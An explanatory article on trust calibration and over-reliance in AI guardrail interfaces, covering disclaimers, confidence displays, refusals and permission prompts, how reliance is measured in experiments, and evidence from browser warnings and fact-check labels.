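# Trust calibration and over-reliance in AI guardrail interfaces

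## What guardrail interfaces show and what calibrated trust means

A guardrail interface is the part of an AI product's screen meant to keep users from harm. It includes notices that the AI can make mistakes, indicators of the system's confidence, explanations and links to sources, refusals, and requests for permission before the software acts on the user's behalf. Most of these measures do not change the AI's accuracy, so they prevent harm only if users follow the system when it is right and doubt or check it when it is wrong. Researchers call trust that closely matches a system's reliability "calibrated trust". The idea comes from work on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, and researchers now apply it to chatbots and AI agents.

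In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public talked to chatbots about invented medical scenarios. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. On ChatGPT's ordinary screen, that second answer would have appeared above the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested on medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*.

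For that line to prevent harm, the reader would have to notice it, apply it to this answer and not just to chatbots in general, look somewhere else, find something that shows the advice is wrong, and then go to the hospital. A frightened reader might skip the middle steps and go anyway. But the same line would also appear under the correct answer. If it makes both readers a little less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, it may save the one who got bad advice and delay the one who got good advice. The test of any such safeguard is whether it helps people tell good output from bad, or only makes them more or less trusting overall.

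### Five devices and the work they leave to the user

The simplest device is a general disclaimer, a fixed notice under every answer. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, quoted an earlier version of ChatGPT's, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and called it clearly inadequate. In *Disclaimer*, a January 2026 ticket in Mozilla's bug tracker, the developer ngrato asked for a similar notice so that users would know the model is not perfect. To catch an error, users who know this still have to decide which information is important, where to check it and when to stop checking. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives more specific advice, telling users to verify quotes, data, technical information and references, and to treat ChatGPT's output as a first draft. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview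 covered in Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* that OpenAI will keep telling people to double-check until the system is provably more reliable than a human expert in every domain.

A confidence display applies to one output or part of it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a research synthesis from Microsoft, describes three forms: numbers, visual marks such as colored highlights, and hedged phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…". Highlights may mark the words that the model scored as less likely to come next. The user has to interpret the signal, decide how much doubt is acceptable, and rely on the answer accordingly. More doubt is acceptable in a restaurant tip than in a drug dose. The display helps only if the signal is accurate, and OpenAI's help page warns that an answer's tone is not a reliable guide, since ChatGPT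 may express high confidence in an incorrect answer.

Explanations and sources give the user something to judge the answer by, but some take much more work to check than others. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which an AI says whether a path runs through a maze. If it answers only yes or no, the user must solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the user can trace the line and see whether it hits a wall. Many explanations are much harder to check than the drawn path, and a paragraph of fluent medical reasoning may take as much knowledge to judge as the diagnosis did. To check a source link, the user has to open the page, find the passage and compare it with the answer. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains that a link alone is not enough because ChatGPT can misunderstand a source, misquote it or mix details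 from different places.

In a refusal, the system tells the user that it won't answer or act, sometimes with a reason or a pointer to other help. The user has no answer to check and must look elsewhere or go without. They also have to work out whether the request was dangerous or the system misread a harmless question. Refusals may also affect how much users trust the answers they do get, since someone who sees a chatbot turn down risky requests could infer that its answers have passed some kind of inspection.

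Permission prompts are used in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Before an action, the agent's software stops, shows what it is about to do, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. The user has to judge the action and its consequences, such as what a line of code will delete. Users can ignore a disclaimer and still get their answer, but ignoring a permission prompt stalls the task, which gives them a constant reason to click "approve".

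All five differ from safeguards that act before the user sees anything. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and schools offer in their own name, separates system-side from user-side responses to AI error. On the system side, an organization can have the model draw its answers from verified documents, or have a person review some outputs before release. Filters that block harmful text are also system-side, and they need nothing from the user, who never learns that the blocked text existed. User-side measures shape what people do with the output that reaches them. A refusal involves both sides, because the system decides to refuse and the user then interprets the message shown in the interface. User-side measures still matter when the model improves, because a correct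 answer helps only someone who follows it.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

The vocabulary for this comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people work with automated equipment, which divided the subject into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. The review named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, because when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, it goes off needlessly so often that operators stop heeding it. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may originate in a design or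 management decision.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See asked why people misuse and disuse automation, and attributed much of this to trust. They opened with cases of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

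Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior. They place the two in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior when circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a machine but not rely on it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. A student with ten minutes to a deadline, for example, may paste in an answer she thinks is probably wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can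 do among the factors other than trust that influence reliance.

Relying on a chatbot means following its answer, and relying on an agent means letting its action go ahead. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the user relies on the AI and whether the AI is right.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance, on the user's own judgment |

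The scheme assumes that every output is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. Passi and colleagues point out that both assumptions often fail for generative AI. An itinerary may be sound except for one closed museum, and a question about a career may have no agreed answer. Researchers also disagree about whether to judge reliance by its outcome or by the strategy behind it. Fok and Weld imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time on some task, working with an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong this time. This is over-reliance if judged by the outcome, even though following the AI was a sensible strategy. Fok and Weld think it is more intuitive to judge by the strategy, but most experiments judge by the outcome.

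Calibrated trust is a property of the user's attitude toward a system. Lee and See divide the match between trust and capability into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is whether the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do; too much is overtrust and too little is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability, so a person who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity has two forms. With high functional specificity, trust attaches to particular functions, so a user might trust a chatbot on grammar but not on case law. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. Writers on AI also use the overlapping terms warranted, justified and appropriate trust, which Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) list among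 the key words of a systematic review. In the fuller sense, calibrated trust includes all of Lee and See's parts, so it rises and falls with the system's reliability, both overall and from one output to the next.

An invented example shows the difference between trust that is calibrated overall and trust that is calibrated from one output to the next. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 answers out of 100 right. A user who believes it is right 90% of the time has the correct level of trust overall, but if she follows every answer, she still follows ten wrong ones. If a warning makes her warier and she rejects 20 answers roughly at random, she rejects on average two wrong answers and 18 right ones. Over-reliance falls from ten cases to eight, but there are now 18 cases of under-reliance. Suppose instead that a signal marks 20 answers as doubtful, including eight of the ten wrong ones. If she rejects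 those 20, she follows only two wrong answers and loses 12 right ones. She rejects the same number of answers as before, but more of them are wrong.

Making people trust AI less is therefore a poor goal for a guardrail interface, and so is making them trust it more. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on risk communication for health chatbots, notes that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether without improving their decisions about it.

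### From skepticism to verification to reliance

Between seeing an answer and acting on it there are intermediate steps, which Blanchard and colleagues separate. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is the act of checking it against another source, and they divide this in two, because a person can attempt a check without finding the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. Each step can happen without the next, as the reader with the headache can show:

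- He doubts the advice to lie down, but it is two in the morning and he is in pain, so he lies down. That is skepticism without verification.
- He searches for "headache dark room" and finds a page on migraine that recommends exactly that. He has attempted to verify the answer, and the error has survived. He may now be more confident than if he had never looked.
- He finds a page that lists a sudden, severe headache as an emergency, and understands that the chatbot was wrong. Then he decides that an ambulance would be a fuss over nothing, and stays in bed. The verification succeeded and the decision did not move.

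People also reject answers without having found an error in them, and sometimes they are right to. When people carefully check a correct answer, they end up following it, as they should, so skepticism is not a failure of trust.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways in which skepticism may start. The output may be implausible, contradict itself or clash with something the reader already knows. Or the reader may know that a certain category of content, such as citations, figures, policy terms or medical guidance, deserves care even when the answer looks good. The second matters for chatbots because a false answer can be as fluent and confident as a true one, so nothing in the text prompts the reader to doubt it. "Check important info" hints at this second kind of skepticism but leaves the reader to work out which categories need care.

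The five devices act at different points in this chain. A general disclaimer is meant to prompt skepticism. A source link makes verification easier for users who already want to verify, but does little for others. A permission prompt appears at the last step, reliance, and depends on the user completing the earlier steps in the few seconds before clicking.

### What each kind of evidence can show

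Court cases and incident reports describe harm, or alleged harm, in detail. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes a suit by Scott Winters, a former pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. A complaint gives one side's account, and even a full trial record would cover only one person, not those who got similar advice, checked it and avoided harm. Incident collections cover more cases. Ibrahim and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, and labeled the cases in which people had relied on an AI without adequate verification or supervision. These counts depend on what gets reported, so a rise could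 reflect more over-reliance, wider use of AI or more press coverage.

Surveys are the natural way to measure trust, because trust is an attitude that nobody can observe from outside. They are weaker on behavior, since respondents can easily write "I always check" when they don't. Blanchard and colleagues caution that satisfaction and self-reported confidence are not sufficient stand-ins for appropriate reliance. But behavior is hard to grade in some fields, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* counts health information among them. It instead asks people how well they think they can tell when relying on the chatbot is appropriate, as well as how much they trust it.

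Logs of real conversations and of approved or rejected prompts record what people do when no researcher has set them a task. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of such conversations, notes that logs record what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Someone who types nothing after a wrong answer may have believed it, checked it in another tab or given up on the chatbot. An "approve" click looks the same whether the user studied the command or never read it.

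Controlled experiments are the best way to show that a device caused a change. The researcher knows which answers are wrong, randomly assigns who sees the notice or highlight, and compares what the groups do. These experiments are somewhat artificial, because a paid volunteer with an invented headache risks little, and a half-hour session cannot show how someone treats a notice after seeing it a thousand times. A change in reliance also does not show which earlier step produced it, so Blanchard and colleagues want skepticism, attempted verification and successful verification recorded separately. The choice of test items also matters a great deal, because if every answer is wrong, a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

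## How appropriate reliance is measured

If a participant in an experiment gives the same wrong answer as the AI, she may have followed it, or she may have made the same mistake by herself. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what she would have answered alone, so most have her answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. This two-stage design comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used it.

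### Why participants answer twice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a 400-person comparison of interventions, used the design with law-school reasoning questions and with estimates of the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. Participants could earn one bonus for their answer alone and another for their answer after seeing the AI's advice, so they had a reason to try both times.

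One-stage studies, which show the advice together with the question, can inflate over-reliance in two ways. First, they count people who would have chosen the wrong answer without the advice. Suppose 100 people are given wrong advice on a question with two options, and 40 of them would have chosen the wrong option anyway. If 55 choose it, the study records 55 cases of over-reliance, although the advice added only 15. Second, Bo and colleagues argue that paid volunteers who see the advice immediately have less reason to work on the question themselves.

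The two-stage design may distort behavior in the other direction, because people who have already given an answer can be slow to change it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes research in which experts who answered first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. Two-stage results apply better to a student who checks her homework against a chatbot than to one who pastes in the question without reading it.

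### Scores for following and rejecting advice

The simplest score is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It can be high just because the AI and the user are both usually right, and approval figures for AI agents have a similar problem. The over-reliance rate is more specific because it measures how often users followed the AI when it was wrong. In two-stage studies, researchers usually exclude cases in which the user's first answer already matched the advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance can't be inferred from those cases.

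For the remaining cases, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that 10 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis drew on:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the user kept the first answer.

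The over-reliance rate for these disagreements is 100% minus relative self-reliance, and the under-reliance rate is 100% minus relative AI reliance. A person who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse, so either score alone is not very informative.

Researchers also disagree about how to score cases where the user and the AI are both wrong. An older convention counts a wrong final answer in these cases as over-reliance, while Schemmer's measures exclude them. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance, because the user gained nothing from it. Two studies with identical data could therefore report different over-reliance rates.

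For numerical answers, people can move part of the way toward the advice. The weight of advice records how far:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 300 chickpeas, sees advice of 400 and settles on 350 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means that she ignored the advice, and one means that she adopted it. The measure becomes erratic when the first guess is already close to the advice. A move from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 gives a weight of −69.3, and Bo and colleagues dropped such outliers. Their results also vary greatly with what counts as reliance. Participants relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any movement toward it counts, but in 32.7% if only near-total adoption does. The formula doesn't account for whether the advice was better than the first guess, so a high weight can be good or bad.

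### When relying and checking pay

Whether someone should follow the AI depends on what she could know beforehand. The researcher Q. Vera Liao sets out the calculation in a lecture, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*. Let Pm be the chance that the AI (the "model") is right and Ph the chance that the user (the "human") is right. A right answer earns a reward R and a wrong one costs a loss L. The average payoffs are:

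- relying on the AI: PmR − (1 − Pm)L, which equals Pm(R + L) − L
- relying on oneself: PhR − (1 − Ph)L, which equals Ph(R + L) − L

The difference is (Pm − Ph)(R + L), so the user should rely on the AI whenever Pm is greater than Ph. R and L don't affect this decision because they are the same whoever gave the answer, but they matter when the stakes are unequal. If the man with the headache goes to the hospital unnecessarily, he loses an evening, but if he stays home with a bleed, he may die. He should go even if he thinks the chatbot's reassurance is probably correct.

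This rule uses the probabilities for the specific case. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall will be right less often in the cases where a skilled user disagrees with it. In Liao's account, people rely inappropriately because they misjudge Pm, Ph or the stakes. A general disclaimer can lower a user's estimate of Pm, but it does so for both right and wrong answers.

She can also check before deciding. Suppose she plans to follow the AI, and a check would cost her c and correct an error, if there is one, with chance q. Assume that the check never spoils a right answer. It then turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability q(1 − Pm), and each time it does so she gains R and avoids L. Checking pays when:

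q(1 − Pm)(R + L) > c

Suppose R + L is worth 100 minutes of her time, and a check takes three minutes and corrects 80% of errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the check saves her eight minutes on average, more than it takes, so it is worth doing. If the AI is right 99% of the time, errors are a tenth as common, so the check saves only 0.8 minutes and is not worth doing. The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also includes the work of redoing faulty output, which makes checking even less attractive.

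A user who checks less as the AI improves may be making a sensible choice, even though some errors then get through. People seem to respond to the costs and benefits of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports maze experiments in which over-reliance fell when a correct answer paid more and when the AI's explanation took less effort to check.

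Real checks also vary in length. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend looking for an error in an AI's draft. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if she misses it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate lets errors through in the same 0.85% of drafts however good the AI is, because she shortens her checks as the AI improves.

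In this model, overestimating the AI's reliability can lose more time than underestimating it. If errors are common enough, a worker who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the losses from missed errors, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses about seven. This favors erring toward doubt, but only when doubt leads to checking. A user who instead rejects the answer unread can lose much more than a few minutes.

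### A warning that lowers over-reliance and accuracy together

In a hypothetical experiment, users and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options each. The AI is right on 60 and the users are right on 40. Only some users see a warning.

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (of 60) | 48 | 36 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (of 40) | 24 | 16 |
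| Right in the end (of 100) | 48 + 16 = 64 | 36 + 24 = 60 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Response bias | −0.55 | 0 |

This warning prevented eight cases of over-reliance but added 12 cases of under-reliance, so users ended up with four fewer right answers. They did no better than if they had followed the AI every time. The warning would look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance.

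The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people follow, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they follow. A function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.253, 80% becomes 0.842 and 40% becomes −0.253. Then:

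sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Without the warning, d′ is 0.842 − 0.253, or about 0.59. With it, d′ is 0.253 + 0.253, or about 0.51. A d′ of zero would mean that users could not tell right advice from wrong. With 100 questions, chance could easily produce a drop this small. Response bias moved much more, from −0.55, a clear readiness to accept advice, to exactly neutral, so the warning made users more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at choosing when to follow it.

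A neutral bias is best only when the user and the AI are about equally accurate. When the AI is right more often, users do better if they lean toward accepting its advice. In this example, the best possible bias at a d′ of 0.59 gives about 64 right answers, which is what users without the warning already had, so only better discrimination could have raised their score.

The result also depends on how many of the disagreements the AI gets right. If users follow the AI at the same rates as before, but it is right in 50 of the 100 disagreements, they get 60 right with or without the warning. If it is right in only 40, the warning raises their score from 56 to 60. Experimenters often include many wrong AI answers to see how people react to them, so a warning that helps in an experiment could still reduce accuracy in a product whose AI is usually right.

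The stakes can also reverse the conclusion, since eight fewer cases of over-reliance outweigh 12 more of under-reliance if following a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accounts for this by defining over-reliance as a standard for accepting AI output that is too lenient for the stakes. It also recommends estimating sensitivity (d′) across several test items, because a single item contains few errors, and a rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite unless researchers correct for it.

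Scores that combine the two kinds of reliance can still have this problem. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following harmful advice, and treat a higher ratio as more appropriate reliance. In the invented experiment, this ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5 while accuracy and sensitivity both fall. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations in a real experiment raised the appropriate reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no sign that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

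Real users can lean toward rejection, unlike the invented ones. Berger and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. By the formulas above, that is a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63 toward rejection. They were right in roughly half of the disagreements, whereas always following the AI would have made them right in about 62%. A warning that only made these people warier would have made them less accurate.

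### Trust ratings, satisfaction and final accuracy

Asking people how much they trust or rely on an AI is much easier than running a two-stage experiment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, found several studies in which people's reports differed from their behavior. A single rating also cannot show whether trust is calibrated from one answer to the next.

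A further weakness of the most common trust questionnaire is that it treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that two separate scales fitted the answers better. A disclaimer might therefore raise distrust without lowering trust by the same amount, and a single score would not separate the two changes.

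Users can be less satisfied with an interface that improves their performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the versions of an interface that they liked and trusted least, because those versions made them think harder.

Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in the review reported, matters to users, but it depends on their own skill and the AI's as well as on how well they judge the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical users, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%, so their scores are 27 points apart even though their reliance is equally good. Meanwhile,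 someone who accepts every answer from a 95% accurate AI without reading it will be right 95% of the time. Fok and Weld still think overall performance is a better goal than appropriate reliance, which is reasonable because users want the right answer, but final accuracy can't show whether a warning helped them recognize it.

### Comparing users with an ideal decision-maker

Comparing accuracy with what was achievable makes it more informative. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses two reference points. The baseline is the better of the scores from always following the user and always following the AI. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks one. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the user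 and the AI can add.

They then consider an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real users did, but can choose the best occasions. The gap between her score and the benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the real users' score and hers is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

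In the invented experiment, the baseline is 60. If the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right, the benchmark is 100 and the gap is 40. Users without the warning followed the AI 72 times. At that rate, the best possible result is to follow all 60 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for a score of 88. The reliance loss is 12 points, or 30% of the gap, and the discrimination loss is 24 points, or 60%. Users with the warning followed the AI 52 times, for a best possible score of 92. Their reliance loss is 20% of the gap, but their discrimination loss is 80%. The warning brought the overall rate of reliance closer to the ideal but made users worse at choosing which answers to follow.

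Guo and colleagues found a similar division in real data when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The experiment had shown no benefit from explaining an AI's answers to law-school questions, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this caused little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Another experiment tested the two-stage design on predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. People who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

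The weak point of this approach is its benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker, which depends on how much she can know. In the invented experiment, the benchmark is 100 if she has perfect knowledge but only about 64 if she is limited to the users' own sensitivity. Users without the warning scored well below the first benchmark but close to the second. When the questions are text, almost every case is unique, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the benchmark by treating the outcomes as known and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between users misjudging the AI and misjudging themselves, and that it assumes a choice between two answers.

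Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures built on separate decisions miss how reliance on a chatbot develops over a conversation, in which an early suggestion may shape every later question. Users may keep one paragraph of an answer, rewrite another and borrow only the general idea of a third. People may also disagree about whether relying on an AI is appropriate because they want different things from the same output. In Liao's lecture, a job seeker wants a persuasive cover letter, an employer wants a truthful one, and rival applicants want a fair contest.

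Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final draft, and judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals, if necessary weeks later. *Offloading Score* (2026) instead estimates how much of a task people hand over, and tests the estimate against how much they later remember. Higher scores were weakly correlated with poorer recall (−0.145). Some people handed over much of the task and still remembered it well, and the paper suggests that heavy reliance can be appropriate when people use the tool to learn.

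## Theories of why warnings lose effect, and records from older systems

Researchers have at least five explanations for why a warning might fail, and each implies a different remedy. People may stop noticing it, learn that it is usually needless, already doubt the source, or believe it but find checking too much work. A warning on some items may also make people trust the unmarked ones more. Records of browser warnings, app permissions, consent dialogs and hospital drug alerts help distinguish between some of these explanations, although none of these records comes from chatbots.

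### Five explanations and their predictions

Habituation means that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. It is largely unconscious, so it can happen even when every warning is accurate. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. If habituation is the problem, a warning should lose effect each time it appears, regain some after a break, and stay effective longer if its appearance keeps changing.

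According to the false-alarm explanation, which Parasuraman and Riley gave for operators who stop heeding alarms, people learn to ignore warnings that are often needless. A warning's effect should therefore depend on the share of warnings that are needless, and a warning that is always right should keep its effect. General disclaimers do badly by this standard. If a chatbot gets 90 answers out of 100 right and each answer carries a disclaimer, 90 of the 100 disclaimers are needless, and that share grows as the chatbot improves. To make a disclaimer's effect last, Bo and colleagues suggest inserting it at varying points in the conversation, which addresses habituation, or showing it only when error rates are particularly high, which addresses false alarms.

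If there is a credibility floor, a warning can do little to people who already doubt the source. The idea, which arose from a trial of a general disclaimer, predicts that the warning will fail with skeptics the first time they see it, while people who trust the source will still respond. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) offers a loose test, because its participants trusted AI information less than financial or medical information. A floor should have made disclaimers matter less for AI, but participants rated the disclaimers' influence almost equally in all three fields (3.24 for AI, 3.27 for finance and 3.23 for medicine). The paper also suggests that people have learned to overlook AI banners, but the evidence is very weak, since a banner at the top of the page scored only 0.01 lower for influence than no disclaimer at all (3.11 versus 3.12). Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a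 sign of honesty, which made them more confident in the information.

People can notice and believe a warning but still not check the answer, because checking may take more time than it is likely to save. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also have limited mental capacity, and may accept an answer without checking it when checking is more than they can manage. If time and effort are the main obstacle, a warning should make people say they are more doubtful without making them check more. Easier checks or higher stakes should change their behavior, as they did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

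The implied truth effect concerns items that carry no warning. If an interface highlights three doubtful sentences in an answer, the user may assume that the rest have passed a check. Selective confidence labels and refusals could also have this effect, but a notice under every answer can't, because it leaves nothing unmarked.

### The implied truth effect in news headlines

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) used a mathematical model to show that this inference can be reasonable. Suppose half of 100 headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine a random half of the 100 and correctly mark the false ones. They mark 25 headlines. Of the 75 left unmarked, 50 are true, so the chance that an unmarked headline is true rises from 50% to 67%. If the fact-checkers also mark the headlines they find to be true, a missing label means only that nobody has checked, and the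 chance returns to 50%.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. In the second, 1,568 people who shared political content on social media said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. This time the warning was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the pictures of 12 of the 16 false headlines.

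| Headline | Rated accuracy (0 to 1), no warnings | Rated accuracy, some warnings | Would consider sharing, no warnings | Would consider sharing, some warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, marked | 0.220 | 0.187 | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, unmarked | 0.220 | 0.229 | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, unmarked | 0.530 | 0.542 | 40.9% | 44.5% |

In the first experiment, both effects were small, but the increase for unmarked headlines was about a third the size of the decrease for marked ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline. In the second experiment, a third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines. As the model predicted, the implied truth effect disappeared in this group, and it reversed slightly.

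People were right, on average, to trust the unmarked headlines more. In the second experiment, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of the headlines in the group without warnings. But willingness to share rose more for the unmarked false headlines than for the unmarked true ones, so people discriminated slightly less between true and false headlines when deciding which unmarked ones to share. The warnings still reduced willingness to share false headlines overall, from 29.8% to about 21% averaged over marked and unmarked items.

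That benefit depends on how many false headlines get a warning. If the effects stayed the same size, putting warnings on less than about 32% of false headlines would make people more willing to share false headlines overall. The implied truth effect would probably shrink, though, because readers who know that fact-checkers examine few headlines have less reason to trust those without a warning.

In the second experiment, which also bears on the credibility floor, warnings reduced sharing from 33.7% to 16.7% for false headlines that suited the reader's politics, and from 26.0% to 14.7% for those that didn't. The effect was smaller where people were more doubtful to begin with, but it was still a drop of 11.3 percentage points, compared with 17.0.

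A literature search found no experiment that tests the implied truth effect on AI answers. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights doubtful passages on web pages, raises the concern and considers using fewer highlights, but says this needs further testing. Bo and colleagues came close with an experiment that highlighted uncertain words in a language model's advice. A direct test would compare how much people trust the same unhighlighted sentence when other sentences are highlighted and when none are. It could also include a version that labels the sentences the system is sure of, like the "TRUE" stamps on headlines.

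### Browser warnings that people heeded

Web browsers interrupt users with a full-page warning when a site may install malicious software (malware) or trick people into giving up passwords (phishing), and with another when they can't verify a site's identity through its security certificate. Many security experts used to assume that people ignored all of these warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested that assumption using records of more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. It measured the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the site.

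| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's identity warning. Laboratory studies had found more disregard, with clickthrough rates of 55% to 80% for a similar Firefox identity warning. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on AI warnings could likewise overstate how often people ignore them.

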